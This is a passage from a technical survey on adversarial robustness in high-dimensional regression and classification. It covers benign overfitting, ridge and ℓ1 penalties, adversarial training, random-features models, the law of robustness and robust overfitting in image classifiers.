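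An attacker can exploit these spikes, and in fixed dimension every other exact interpolator has the same weakness. With 1,000 training inputs spread over the interval from 0 to 1, a perturbation of at most 0.01 can move a typical test input onto any of about 20 training inputs. The model returns the noisy training response at each of these inputs, so the attacker picks the one with the largest noise. Under Gaussian noise, the resulting error is typically about 2.1σ, and it keeps growing slowly as the number of training inputs within the perturbation range increases.

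### The norm that an attacker exploits

In the linear example, training inputs are too far apart for a small perturbation to reach one of them from a test input. The attacker instead exploits the norm of the weak coefficients. Each correction has a squared length of about r²/s, so fitting the noise at all n points gives

‖weak coefficients‖² ≈ σ²n/s.

With n = 1,000 and s = 10, the squared norm is about 100, compared with 1 for θ0. An attack of size 0.5 can therefore move a prediction by about 5, whereas the response has a standard deviation of 1.4.

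Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this happens generally in benign settings. They show that the expected squared norm of the interpolator is at least a constant times σ²n/s, where s is the total variance of all directions beyond k*. If σ²n/s goes to infinity, the excess risk goes to zero and the adversarial risk goes to infinity for every fixed attack size. They measure adversarial risk against θ0·x rather than the noisy response, which does not affect this conclusion.

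The ratio s/n acts as the ridge penalty on the strong coefficients, so it must be small for the interpolator to recover the signal, as benign overfitting requires. But robustness requires a small norm, and the interpolator can fit the noise with a small norm only if s/n is large. The next table varies s in the example, keeping 100,000 weak coordinates and ε = 0.5.

| Total weak variance s | Excess risk | Coefficient norm | Adversarial risk |
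|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 32 | 277 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 10 | 34 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The null predictor has an adversarial risk of 2.0 in every row, so the interpolator never beats it under this attack. Adding more weak coordinates with the same total variance would lower the noise term n/N, but it would not make the interpolator more robust, because the norm depends only on n, σ² and s.

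The interpolator's adversarial risk is high even when the attack cannot change the true answer. Nearly all of the interpolator's norm lies in directions orthogonal to θ0, so a label-preserving attack of size 0.5 still gives an adversarial risk of about 34 when s = 10. Under the same attack, θ0 keeps its standard risk of 1.

This failure requires noise. Hao and Zhang note that with noiseless responses the interpolator is a projection of θ0, so its norm cannot exceed ‖θ0‖. Donhauser and colleagues found that interpolation reduces robustness even without noise, but only by a bounded amount.

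The result also depends on measuring attacks by Euclidean length. Along the weak coefficients, ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01, so an attack of size 0.5 is fifty standard deviations long. If the attacker had to scale the perturbation to the natural variation in each direction, an attack of size 0.5 would move the interpolator's prediction by about 0.5, the same as for θ0. Euclidean length is a suitable measure when the attacker can alter the raw measurements freely, but not when the attacker must produce inputs that look typical of the data.

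Hao and Zhang prove a parallel result for two-layer neural networks that are wide enough for training to follow a linear approximation.

### Can regularisation remove the conflict?

In the example with s = 10, a ridge penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces the adversarial risk from 34 to about 2.5 and the excess risk from 0.020 to 0.018. Increasing λ to 1 reduces the adversarial risk to about 1.78, close to the lowest possible value of 1.76, but raises the excess risk to about 0.25.

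Hao and Zhang nevertheless prove a trade-off for ridge regression under further conditions. Any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the excess risk larger than the interpolator's by a factor that grows without limit. The result compares rates, so both excess risks could still go to zero. The conditions require the signal to spread over many directions and the variances to fall slowly, so that a penalty strong enough to control the norm also removes a noticeable part of the signal. The example does not meet them, because its signal lies entirely in ten strong directions. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that when the variances or the signal fall off quickly, a model restricted to the leading directions can be both accurate and robust. They object that practitioners usually do not know how many directions to keep, although in the example a ridge penalty works without that knowledge.

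Adversarial training at a fixed radius also avoids the failure. It returns the minimum-norm interpolator only up to the interpolation radius. In the example, this radius is about 0.03 by the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues, far below the attack size of 0.5. In general, the interpolation radius is about √(s/(2n log n)), which is the earlier isotropic approximation with s in place of d. Under a benign spectrum, s/n tends to zero, so the interpolation radius does too, and adversarial training at any fixed ε eventually stops fitting the noise exactly. The divergence that Hao and Zhang prove therefore applies to ordinary training, or to adversarial training with a very small radius.

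### Benign overfitting under attack in classification

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their inputs again have the form yμ + noise, but a small fraction η of the labels are wrong. They train the classifier adversarially by gradient descent until it fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Under the conditions below, its standard error and robust error both come close to η, about the best any classifier can achieve when the test labels contain the same errors.

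The theorem requires d to be at least of order n² log n and the attack to be smaller than both a fixed constant and the margin of the training data. For the errors to approach η, ‖μ‖ must also grow like d^r, with r above 1/4 and at most 1/2.

Chen and colleagues tested the condition on r with 50 training samples, 10% wrong labels and Euclidean attacks of size 0.1. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.3 or d^0.4, both errors fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.2, they fell and then rose. The training error was zero throughout.

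The result depends strongly on how fast the class means separate as the dimension d grows. In a calculation for the maximum-margin classifier with 50 samples, 10% wrong labels and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary grows from about 8 noise standard deviations when d is 10,000 to about 20 when d is a million, so an attack of fixed size becomes negligible in comparison. With ‖μ‖ = d^0.2, the distance falls from 2.0 to 1.4 over the same range, and the classifier gets worse even without an attack.

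This result differs from Hao and Zhang's because only the sign of the prediction matters in classification. Adversarial training does not explain the difference, since a Euclidean attack does not change which classifier has the largest margin.

In regression, the total variance of the weak directions must be small relative to n, or the interpolator shrinks the signal to almost nothing. Shrinkage does not hurt a classifier, because only the sign of its output matters, so the total noise variance, which is of order d, can be far larger than n. Very small coefficients are then enough to fit the wrong labels. If the classes are far enough apart, the small signal left in the coefficients still gives the correct sign, even under attack.

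Hao and Zhang attribute the difference to low noise in the classification model. This is correct by their threshold, which compares σ² with s/n. In the classification model, s/n is about d/n and grows without limit, so even a constant rate of wrong labels counts as low noise. But lowering the noise alone would not reproduce the classification result in regression, where a large s/n destroys the signal.

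The guarantee is also narrower for attacks that can change many coordinates at once. For attack norms between the Euclidean and ℓ∞ norms, Chen and colleagues' theorem requires ε to shrink as d grows for the robust error to approach η. They claim benign overfitting under attack only for certain data distributions, and contrast their theorem with earlier experiments on real images, where overfitting reduced robustness.

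## Sparsity, penalties and extra data

When d exceeds n, the training data carry no information about the part of θ0 outside the span of the inputs, so consistency requires further assumptions or data. An analyst can assume that θ0 is sparse, or collect more inputs, with or without responses. Sparsity can restore consistency even when d is far larger than n. Inputs without responses cannot restore consistency alone, but they reveal the covariance of the inputs, which affects the robust target.

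### Adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty

Xing, Song and Cheng add λ‖θ‖₁, a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, to the adversarial training loss. Adding the same penalty to the ordinary squared error gives the Lasso. The penalty has a corner at zero in every coordinate, so a coefficient stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the loss faster than it raises the penalty. A ridge penalty shrinks coefficients but does not set them to exactly zero.

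Their theorem assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs, a θ0 with s nonzero coefficients, and Euclidean attacks of a fixed size ε below √(π/2)‖θ0‖/v, the threshold at which the null predictor becomes optimal. The penalty must satisfy

λ/v → 0 and λ/v ≥ c√(s log d/n)

for some large constant c, and must also be large compared with the smoothing of the attack. With probability tending to one, the adversarial risk then approaches its minimum, relative to v², and the ℓ1 distance between the estimate and the robust target θ* is at most of order λ.

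Both conditions on λ can hold only if s log d/n goes to zero, which still allows d to be much larger than n. The bound on the distance makes most sense when s stays fixed, because the penalty shrinks each nonzero coefficient towards zero by an amount proportional to λ, and the total error therefore grows with s.

Sparsity makes a large difference in the running example with n = 1000, d = 100,000 and ε = 0.5. Suppose that θ0 still has length one but has only ten nonzero coefficients, all equal. According to the limiting theory of the Lasso, the ordinary Lasso with its best penalty has an excess risk of about 0.15, compared with 1.00 for the minimum-norm interpolator. The Lasso does not account for the attack, but its penalty shrinks the coefficients, which keeps its adversarial risk to about 1.84. The adversarial risk is 2.17 for adversarial training without a penalty, 2.00 for the null predictor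 and 1.76 for the best linear predictor.

The theorem does not guarantee a result this good at n = 1000. Even with c = 1, the penalty it requires would set every coefficient to zero in this example. The theorem shows that the penalised method succeeds once n is large enough, but at realistic sample sizes λ still has to be chosen by tuning.

### A sparse θ0 with a robust target that is not sparse

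The theorem assumes isotropic inputs partly because correlations can destroy the sparsity of the target. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the robust target is θ* = (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ0 for some κ ≥ 0. Suppose two inputs have variance one and correlation 0.5, and only the first affects the response, so θ0 = (1, 0). With κ = 1, the robust target is about (0.47, 0.13).

The second input gets a nonzero coefficient because it partly duplicates the first. Splitting the weight between the two inputs shortens the coefficient vector, which limits how much an attack of bounded Euclidean size can change the prediction. Xing, Song and Cheng note that the robust target stays sparse when the active inputs are uncorrelated with the inactive ones. When many inactive inputs are correlated with active ones, an ℓ1 penalty on θ pushes the estimate away from the robust target.

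Xing, Zhang and Cheng avoid this problem by assuming that θ0 is sparse instead. The first stage of their plug-in method, which estimates θ0 and Σ separately, can then use the Lasso instead of least squares, and the final estimate need not be sparse. But estimating Σ from fewer samples than coordinates requires another assumption. They assume that the inputs have a natural order and that covariances shrink with distance in that order, so that the covariances of any input with those more than k places away sum to at most a constant times k^(−α).

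Under both assumptions, they prove that no estimator of θ* can have a worst-case expected squared error below the order of the larger of

sσ²(1 + log(d/s))/n and R² n^(−2α/(2α+1)),

where R is the largest allowed length of θ0. The second term comes from estimating Σ. Without sparsity, the bound is of order d/n.

Two-stage methods can also shrink the coefficients twice. In the running example, the Lasso shortens the coefficient vector to a length of about 0.67. If the second stage treats that vector as the true coefficients and allows for response noise, it removes two thirds of the remaining length, and the adversarial risk rises from 1.84 to 1.86. Removing only 30% would have lowered the risk to 1.80.

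### Tests on images

Xing, Song and Cheng also tried the ℓ1 penalty on neural networks. In the first test, a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units learned from a small random selection of MNIST training images to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 under Euclidean attacks of size 3. The network classified every training image correctly, attacked or not, both with and without the penalty. Over 30 repetitions, the penalty significantly increased accuracy on attacked test images. Accuracy on unaltered images quickly approached 99% with or without the penalty as the number of training images grew.

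This test has few samples and many coordinates, like the setting of the theorem. Unlike the theorem, it uses a nonlinear model and a classification task, so it supports the general idea of the remedy more than the specific conditions.

The second test used a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, size 0.5 | no | 84.3% | 61.8% |
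| Euclidean, size 0.5 | yes | 86.6% | 63.1% |
| ℓ∞, size 8/255 | no | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| ℓ∞, size 8/255 | yes | 84.8% | 54.3% |

The researchers trained on the full dataset of 50,000 images, each with 3,072 input values. They note that their theorem concerns small n and large d, whereas n is large here, so the experiment does not test the theorem. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose by about two percentage points, which suggests that the penalty acted as a general regulariser.

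### How ℓ∞ attacks replace the penalty

Adversarial training under ℓ∞ attacks already contains an ℓ1 penalty, because the ℓ1 norm replaces the Euclidean norm in the training loss. For small ε, the ε² term is negligible and the rest of the loss resembles a Lasso with penalty λ = 2ε × (mean of |rᵢ|), where rᵢ are the residuals. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two methods on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. The fitted coefficients followed almost identical paths as the penalty or attack strength varied.

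The main difference is in how an analyst sets the strength. The standard guarantee for the Lasso requires λ to be at least three times the largest absolute entry of Xᵀw/n, where w is the vector of noise terms. That threshold is proportional to the noise level σ, which is usually unknown. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, the corresponding condition is

ε > 3‖Xᵀw‖∞/‖w‖₁.

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the threshold stays the same. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the threshold is of order √(log d/n). Adversarial training adapts to the noise level because its penalty contains the average residual, which grows with the noise.

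The square-root Lasso, which minimises √(mean of rᵢ²) + λ‖θ‖₁, was designed to have the same property. Both it and adversarial training also defend against an adversary who adds a matrix of disturbances to the training inputs X to make the residual vector as long as possible. The adversary has a separate budget for each row of the matrix (one sample) in adversarial training, and for each column (one variable across all samples) in the square-root Lasso.

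When ε exceeds the threshold, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the average squared difference between θ̂·xᵢ and θ0·xᵢ over the training inputs by

8ε‖θ0‖₁ (‖w‖₁/n + 10ε‖θ0‖₁).

If ‖θ0‖₁ stays bounded and ε is of order √(log d/n), the bound shrinks at the same rate, even if θ0 is not sparse. An interpolator cannot satisfy the bound for large n, because it reproduces the noise and so its error at the training inputs is about σ². The recommended radius must therefore exceed the interpolation radius when n is large enough.

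They tried this rule on a wheat dataset, predicting a trait from genetic markers. Because the true noise w was unknown, they used a random Gaussian vector in its place to set ε. The resulting model was about as accurate as a Lasso whose penalty they chose by cross-validation, which repeatedly refits the model and tests it on held-out data. With 1,000 markers, well-tuned ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso both clearly outperformed the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. As the number of markers grew, the three methods became similarly accurate.

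These guarantees concern accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the attack serves as a form of regularisation. The attack radius shrinks as n grows, so the target approaches θ0 and the theory does not show that the model resists an attack of fixed size.

### Faster rates and grouped variables

*High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves a faster rate when θ0 has only s nonzero coefficients. With ε of order √(log d/n), the squared prediction error at the training inputs is of order s log d/n. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case over such θ0.

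Their proof needs the restricted eigenvalue condition. When d exceeds n, some nonzero vectors u satisfy Xu = 0, so adding u to the coefficients does not change the training predictions. The condition requires ‖Xu‖/√n to be at least a fixed multiple of ‖u‖ whenever most of u is on s coordinates. Two different sparse coefficient vectors then cannot give the same training predictions. Input variables that nearly duplicate one another violate the condition.

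The constants in the theorem are large. In the running example, with d = 100,000 and ten equal nonzero coefficients, the recommended radius is about 0.6, but ℓ∞ adversarial training returns the null predictor at a radius of about 0.34. The rate is therefore more informative than the recommended radius, and an analyst would use a smaller multiple of √(log d/n).

Xie and Huo also consider variables that belong together, such as genes in the same pathway or the indicator variables for one categorical factor. They give the attacker a separate Euclidean budget for each group. The dual norm then adds up the Euclidean lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors, so training tends to keep or drop whole groups. If the nonzero coefficients lie in g of L groups, and those g groups contain m coefficients in total, the error bound is of order

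(m + g log L)/n.

Grouping helps when the nonzero coefficients fill a few groups. In the simulation, eight of 500 coefficients were nonzero, filling two of 125 groups of four. The grouped bound is proportional to 8 + 2 log 125, or about 18, compared with 8 log 500, or about 50, for ordinary ℓ∞ training. If the eight coefficients had been in eight different groups, the grouped figure would have been about 71.

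The simulated errors agreed with the theory. For sample sizes from 50 to 400, the error of both methods fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the grouped method had the lower error throughout. The experiment used only five repetitions at each sample size, and its groups matched the true coefficients exactly.

### Which norm to penalise

An ℓ1 penalty can also help because it matches the attack, whether or not θ0 is sparse. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues study this effect in classification in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024). They derive exact errors for the proportional regime with isotropic Gaussian inputs and tune the strength of each penalty separately.

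Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty gives a lower robust error than the ridge penalty when the attack is strong and n/d is small. When n = d and the penalty is the sum of |θⱼ|^r, the best r moves smoothly from 2 (the ridge penalty) to 1 (the ℓ1 penalty) as the attack gets stronger. The ridge penalty was expected to be best without an attack because the data are Gaussian, so the advantage of the ℓ1 penalty comes from the attack.

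With very little data, the advantage comes from the boundary error. As n/d goes to zero, this error vanishes under the ℓ1 penalty but not under the other penalties tested.

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε moves a classifier's score by ε‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖ standard deviations. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.02, this is about 1.6 if the weights are spread over all coordinates like Gaussian noise, and 0.06 if ten weights are equal and the rest are zero. If neither classifier predicts better than chance without an attack, their robust errors are about 94% and 53%. With so little data, the ℓ1 penalty mainly prevents the attacker from making a useless classifier much worse than one that always gives the same answer.

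The same matching principle applies to attacks that can change the input further in some directions than in others. Vilucchio and colleagues find that penalising the dual of the attack norm again gives the lowest robust error in their comparisons, and that its advantage grows with ε. They also prove an upper bound on the gap between robust training and test error. One term of the bound is proportional to ε times the largest dual norm among the coefficient vectors that the penalty allows, so penalising that norm directly controls the term.

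Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) show in *Robust Linear Regression* that a mismatch between the attack and the training method can greatly increase adversarial risk, even with unlimited data. For Euclidean attacks, ordinary gradient descent stopped at the right time has an adversarial risk, measured against θ0·x, of at most 1.69 times the optimum. For other attacks, its risk can exceed the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

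In one of their examples, the inputs are isotropic with two coordinates, θ0 = (0.1, 1), and an attack of size one can change the first coordinate by up to 10 or the second by up to 0.1. Gradient descent started from zero can only reach rescaled versions of θ0, and the best of these has an adversarial risk of about 0.91. Setting the first coefficient of θ0 to zero reduces accuracy only slightly and gives an adversarial risk of about 0.04.

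Their remedy for a general attack norm replaces the adversarial risk by a simpler function,

(√((θ − θ0)ᵀΣ(θ − θ0)) + ε‖θ‖*)²,

where ‖θ‖* is the dual norm. This function is never below the adversarial risk and at most about 11% above it, so its minimiser comes within 11% of the lowest possible risk. In practice, estimates replace θ0 and Σ, and their errors add to the risk.

### Unlabelled and generated data

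Extra inputs without responses improve the estimate of Σ. Xing, Zhang and Cheng bound the excess adversarial risk of their two-stage estimator by a term of order ‖θ̂0 − θ0‖‖θ0‖ plus a term of order ‖θ0‖²√‖Σ̂ − Σ‖, where θ̂0 and Σ̂ are the first-stage estimates and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest error of Σ̂ in any direction. Unlimited unlabelled inputs remove the second term but not the first, because inputs alone provide no information about how the response depends on them.

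*Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) studies a related method in the proportional regime, with isotropic inputs. The method fits ridge regression to n labelled samples, then uses the fitted model to generate responses for an unlimited number of new inputs, adding noise of the correct variance. It then runs adversarial training on the generated data alone.

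With isotropic inputs, the last step can only multiply the first-stage estimate by a constant. The generated responses contain no information about θ0 beyond what the labelled samples provided, so the direction of the estimate does not improve. The benefit comes from more shrinkage. Adversarial training on a few labelled samples stays close to the interpolator, while unlimited generated data make interpolation impossible and let the attack shrink the coefficients.

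Whether the two-stage method helps depends on d/n. In simulations with 100 labelled samples, ε = 0.3 and almost no ridge penalty, Xing found that it beat ordinary training. When d/n was large, it also beat adversarial training on the labelled samples.

The running example shows the same pattern at ε = 0.5. With n = d/2, the two-stage method without a ridge penalty has an adversarial risk of about 2.9, compared with 4.2 for adversarial training on the labelled data. With n = 2d, the figures are 2.6 and 2.3, so the generated data make matters worse. The null predictor, at 2.0, beats both methods at both ratios. (These figures are calculations from the limiting formulas.)

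A ridge penalty in the first stage improves the method, but the penalty that predicts best without an attack is too weak under attack. With 50 labelled samples, 200 coordinates and little noise, Xing found that the best penalty was close to zero without an attack, about 1 at ε = 0.3, about 3 at ε = 0.5, and too large to show on the plot at ε = 0.7.

Xing conjectures that the best penalty changes because bias and variance carry different weights in the adversarial risk. The calculation for the Lasso suggests a more specific reason: the second stage uses its input as if it were exact. In this simulation, the second stage is calculated with a residual standard deviation of about 0.1, while the real figure on new data is closer to 0.9. It therefore underestimates the damage from an attack and shrinks too little, and a stronger first-stage penalty compensates for this.

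The best penalty at ε = 0.7 is very large because it has to shrink the coefficients to zero. In this simulation, the cosine of the angle between the first-stage estimate and θ0 is at most about 0.5. By the small-step argument from the proportional regime, no multiple of such an estimate beats the null predictor once ε exceeds about 0.62.

An analyst should therefore choose the first-stage penalty by its performance under attack. Xing derives a shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation that avoids refitting the two-stage method for every labelled sample.

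Unlabelled data are more valuable when θ0 is sparse and the inputs are correlated. The Lasso can then estimate θ0 from fewer than d labelled samples if the correlations are not too strong. With far more than d unlabelled inputs, the analyst can also estimate Σ without assuming that covariances fade with distance. Both terms of Xing, Zhang and Cheng's bound can then go to zero while d stays far above the number of labelled samples.

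## Neural networks: which ratio matters

A linear model has one coefficient per input coordinate, so d/n compares the sample size with both the size of the inputs and the size of the model. In a neural network, these two sizes can differ greatly, because a designer can multiply the number of parameters by a thousand without changing the inputs. Real images also vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. Applying the linear results to a network therefore requires choosing which quantity to use as d.

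### Three meanings of dimension

The input dimension d is the number of input coordinates. The parameter count p is how many numbers training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions or factors along which the inputs really vary, and effective rank is one way to measure it. In linear regression with isotropic inputs, all three are equal.

Standard image datasets have many more training images than input coordinates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 coordinates. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and networks usually receive each one as 150,528 coordinates.

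*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attacks is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network whose name gives its depth and width. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) lists 267 million parameters for the depth-70 version and 316 million for the depth-82 version, which suggests about 365 million for depth 94. ConvNeXt-L, which is used for robust ImageNet models, has about 198 million parameters.

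| Training data | Network | Samples per input coordinate | Samples per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 16 | 0.00014 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 8.5 | 0.0065 |
| 300 million generated CIFAR-10 images | WideResNet-94-16 | 98,000 | 0.8 |

The two ratios imply different regimes. With 16 or 8.5 samples per coordinate, least squares on isotropic inputs would have an excess risk of only about 7% or 13% of the noise variance, respectively. With p in place of d, the first two rows are deep in the very-high-dimensional regime. Using generated images, as in the third row, changes both ratios by a factor of thousands.

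The intrinsic dimension can matter more than either count. Suppose 1,000 inputs have 100,000 coordinates but lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, with variance one in each direction of that subspace. Least squares started from zero then has an excess risk of 0.01 in the running example, the same as if d were ten.

However, an attacker can still move the input in all 100,000 dimensions. Ordinary gradient descent leaves the coefficients at their starting values in directions where the inputs don't vary. If each coefficient starts at a random value with standard deviation 0.01, this unchanged part of the coefficients has a length of about 3.2. It doesn't affect ordinary predictions, but it raises the adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 from about 2.1 to 6.4. These figures are calculated from the linear model. Adversarial training would shrink the unchanged part.

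Vilucchio and colleagues find a similar pattern in linear classification when the input variances fall off as a power law. If the true rule uses the direction of largest variance, fewer inputs are vulnerable to label-preserving attacks when the variances fall off faster. But a classifier whose errors lie in the low-variance directions is still more vulnerable than one whose errors lie in the high-variance directions. Low intrinsic dimension makes learning easier, but it doesn't limit the directions in which an attacker can change an input.

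### Wide networks that behave like linear models

Xing and colleagues extend both of their linear results to a two-layer network with h hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√h) Σ aⱼ φ(θⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation function. Training adjusts the vectors θⱼ and leaves the output weights aⱼ fixed, so p = hd. The responses still come from the linear model.

For a smooth activation with φ(0) = 0, training starts from very small weights. Near zero, φ(t) is close to φ′(0)t, so the network computes approximately β·x, with

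β = (φ′(0)/√h) Σ aⱼθⱼ.

A gradient step on the network moves β in the same direction as a step of linear regression, but with the learning rate multiplied by φ′(0)²‖a‖²/h, where a is the vector of output weights. With more hidden units, each unit contributes less to β and stays closer to zero, where the approximation is accurate. Researchers call this lazy training because the weights of each unit barely move.

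Both conclusions from the linear case then carry over. Adversarial training reaches the minimal adversarial risk when n is large enough relative to d, but only the null predictor's risk when d/n goes to infinity. In either case the number of parameters can exceed n by any factor, so d/n determines the outcome here.

The required width is far beyond practical networks. With output weights of order one and a fixed response variance, the theorem for smooth activations requires (d log n)/√h to go to zero. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this expression falls to one only when h reaches about 1.1 billion hidden units, or more than three trillion weights.

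A separate theorem covers the ReLU activation, φ(t) = max(t, 0), and needs no minimum width. It assumes that training starts from zero weights and that the positive and negative output weights balance. With plenty of symmetric data, units with positive and negative output weights learn opposite directions. Their combined output is proportional to max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0), which equals t, so the network is again linear.

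Smoothing the attack, a practical lesson from the linear analysis, also helped in a deeper network. Xing and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 under Euclidean attacks of size 3, weakening the attack where its direction is unstable. Over ten repetitions, this smoothing raised accuracy slightly on attacked images and greatly on unaltered ones.

### Random features: when extra parameters hurt

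*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) analyses a network in which p and d have separate effects. Its first layer consists of p fixed random unit vectors, and adversarial training adjusts only the p output weights. The responses are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and n, d and p grow in proportion to one another.

Without an attack, the risk follows a double-descent curve that peaks at p = n and is lowest when p is far larger than n. Under attack, adding parameters often increases the adversarial risk. With three samples per coordinate, no noise and attacks of size up to 0.5, this risk is lowest at a finite p above n, then rises. With attacks of size 0.1 and many samples per coordinate, it can be lowest at a p below n. In one setting with 100 samples per coordinate, it rises with p over the whole range plotted. In simulations with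 n = 300 and d = 100, gradient descent closely matched the theoretical curves.

The results for strong attacks are weaker evidence about overparameterisation. Hassani and Javanmard find that for attacks of size 1 or more, the trained model is worse than the null predictor at every p. But at their noise variance of 0.5, the threshold calculated earlier implies that the null predictor is the best linear predictor once ε reaches 1.02, and at ε = 1 even the best linear model is barely better than the null predictor.

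These findings differ from those for lazy networks because the hidden units use a different part of the activation. In a lazy network, the input to each unit is close to zero, where the activation is nearly linear. In a random features model, the inputs have a typical size of one, so the bend in the ReLU matters. Hassani and Javanmard show that this model behaves like a linear model with Gaussian features of the same covariance. For their activation, the part proportional to w·x, where w is the unit's random vector, accounts for about 73% of a feature's variance. The other 27% is useless for predicting a linear response but can help fit noise. Once there are enough features to represent the signal, adding more mainly helps the model fit noise, which an attacker can exploit.

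### The law of robustness

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, known as the law of robustness. They argued that a model needs about n × d parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, far more than the n that usually suffice to fit the data.

Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of movement in the input. For inputs of length one, Hassani and Javanmard summarise the bound as

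L ≥ c√(nd/p),

where c is a constant. It holds for distributions with a property called isoperimetry, such as the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere.

On such a distribution, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d across typical inputs. If it fits noisy responses, its values at the n training inputs must be correlated with the noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the probability of a strong enough correlation is only about e^(−nd/L²) for a function chosen before seeing the data, and a model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions. So one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least of order nd/L².

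For the original CIFAR-10 images, nd is about 154 million. A WideResNet-94-16 has more parameters than that. For ImageNet, nd is about 190 billion. These figures probably overstate the number of parameters required, because images do not fill the input space evenly and the d in the bound should reflect how they vary.

The requirement also depends on the size of the attack. Hassani and Javanmard note that on the unit sphere, attacks much larger than 1/√d make the robust error approach one for any model. Against attacks of order 1/√d, a Lipschitz constant of order √d is small enough, and the bound allows a constant of that size once p is of order n rather than nd. An attack of fixed size on isotropic inputs is equivalent to one of order 1/√d on the unit sphere, because isotropic inputs have length about √d.

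The law does not contradict the random-features result, because the law applies only to models that fit the training data, noise included. Hassani and Javanmard do not require this, and a model with few parameters can be smooth if it does not fit the noise. They also calculate the average risk after adversarial training with a fixed first layer, while the law bounds the smoothness of every such fit in a class of models, whether or not training would find it.

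Having enough parameters for smooth interpolation does not guarantee low adversarial risk, because a smooth fit can still predict badly. When d is far above n, the minimum-norm interpolator has a Lipschitz constant of about v√n after the inputs are rescaled to length one, where v² is the response variance. A linear model has p = d, so the law's lower bound is of order √n, and the interpolator's Lipschitz constant is close to that bound. Yet in the isotropic model it predicts no better than the null predictor.

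### Robust overfitting in deep networks

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter first documented robust overfitting in deep networks, in which accuracy on attacked test images can fall as adversarial training continues. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists robust generalisation as a persistent challenge and notes that guarantees for it unavoidably depend on dimension unless the data have additional structure.

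A common remedy is early stopping, which acts much like a ridge penalty. Developers set aside some training images, measure the network's accuracy on them under attack during training, and keep the most accurate version.

Recent experiments trace the problem to memorisation. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, divided training images into those they classed as learnable and unlearnable under attack, then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable ones. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, and its robust accuracy on test data fell as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did far more damage. The unlearnable images therefore seem to contribute little that generalises, but fitting them causes the decline.

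The input dimension alone cannot explain this ability to memorise. With 3,072 isotropic coordinates, a linear classifier can typically fit random binary labels on at most about 6,000 points, far fewer than the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. A deep network can fit many more because of its additional parameters. Xing and colleagues likewise attribute the overfitting in their linear theorem to input dimension, but attribute the overfitting observed by Rice, Wong and Kolter to overparameterisation.

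Fitting the training data closely does not always harm robustness. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on synthetic data with 2 to 22 training samples. As training continued, robustness improved consistently only when both the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio were large enough. The theory requires n times the squared signal-to-noise ratio to be at least of constant order. In models of this kind, the signal-to-noise ratio is usually the length of the signal divided by the length of the whole noise vector, which grows like √d. At a fixed signal strength, the condition is therefore a lower bound on n/d and does not involve p.

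### What generated data change

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains the same vision transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. The ℓ∞ attacks can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The next table gives accuracy on test images after 1,000 epochs.

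| Share of generated images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Since d and p are the same in every row, the gain of 17 percentage points under attack comes from the data. Part of this gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, because Wu and colleagues tested the final version of each network instead of stopping early. An early-stopped network trained only on real images might have scored above 56.9%.

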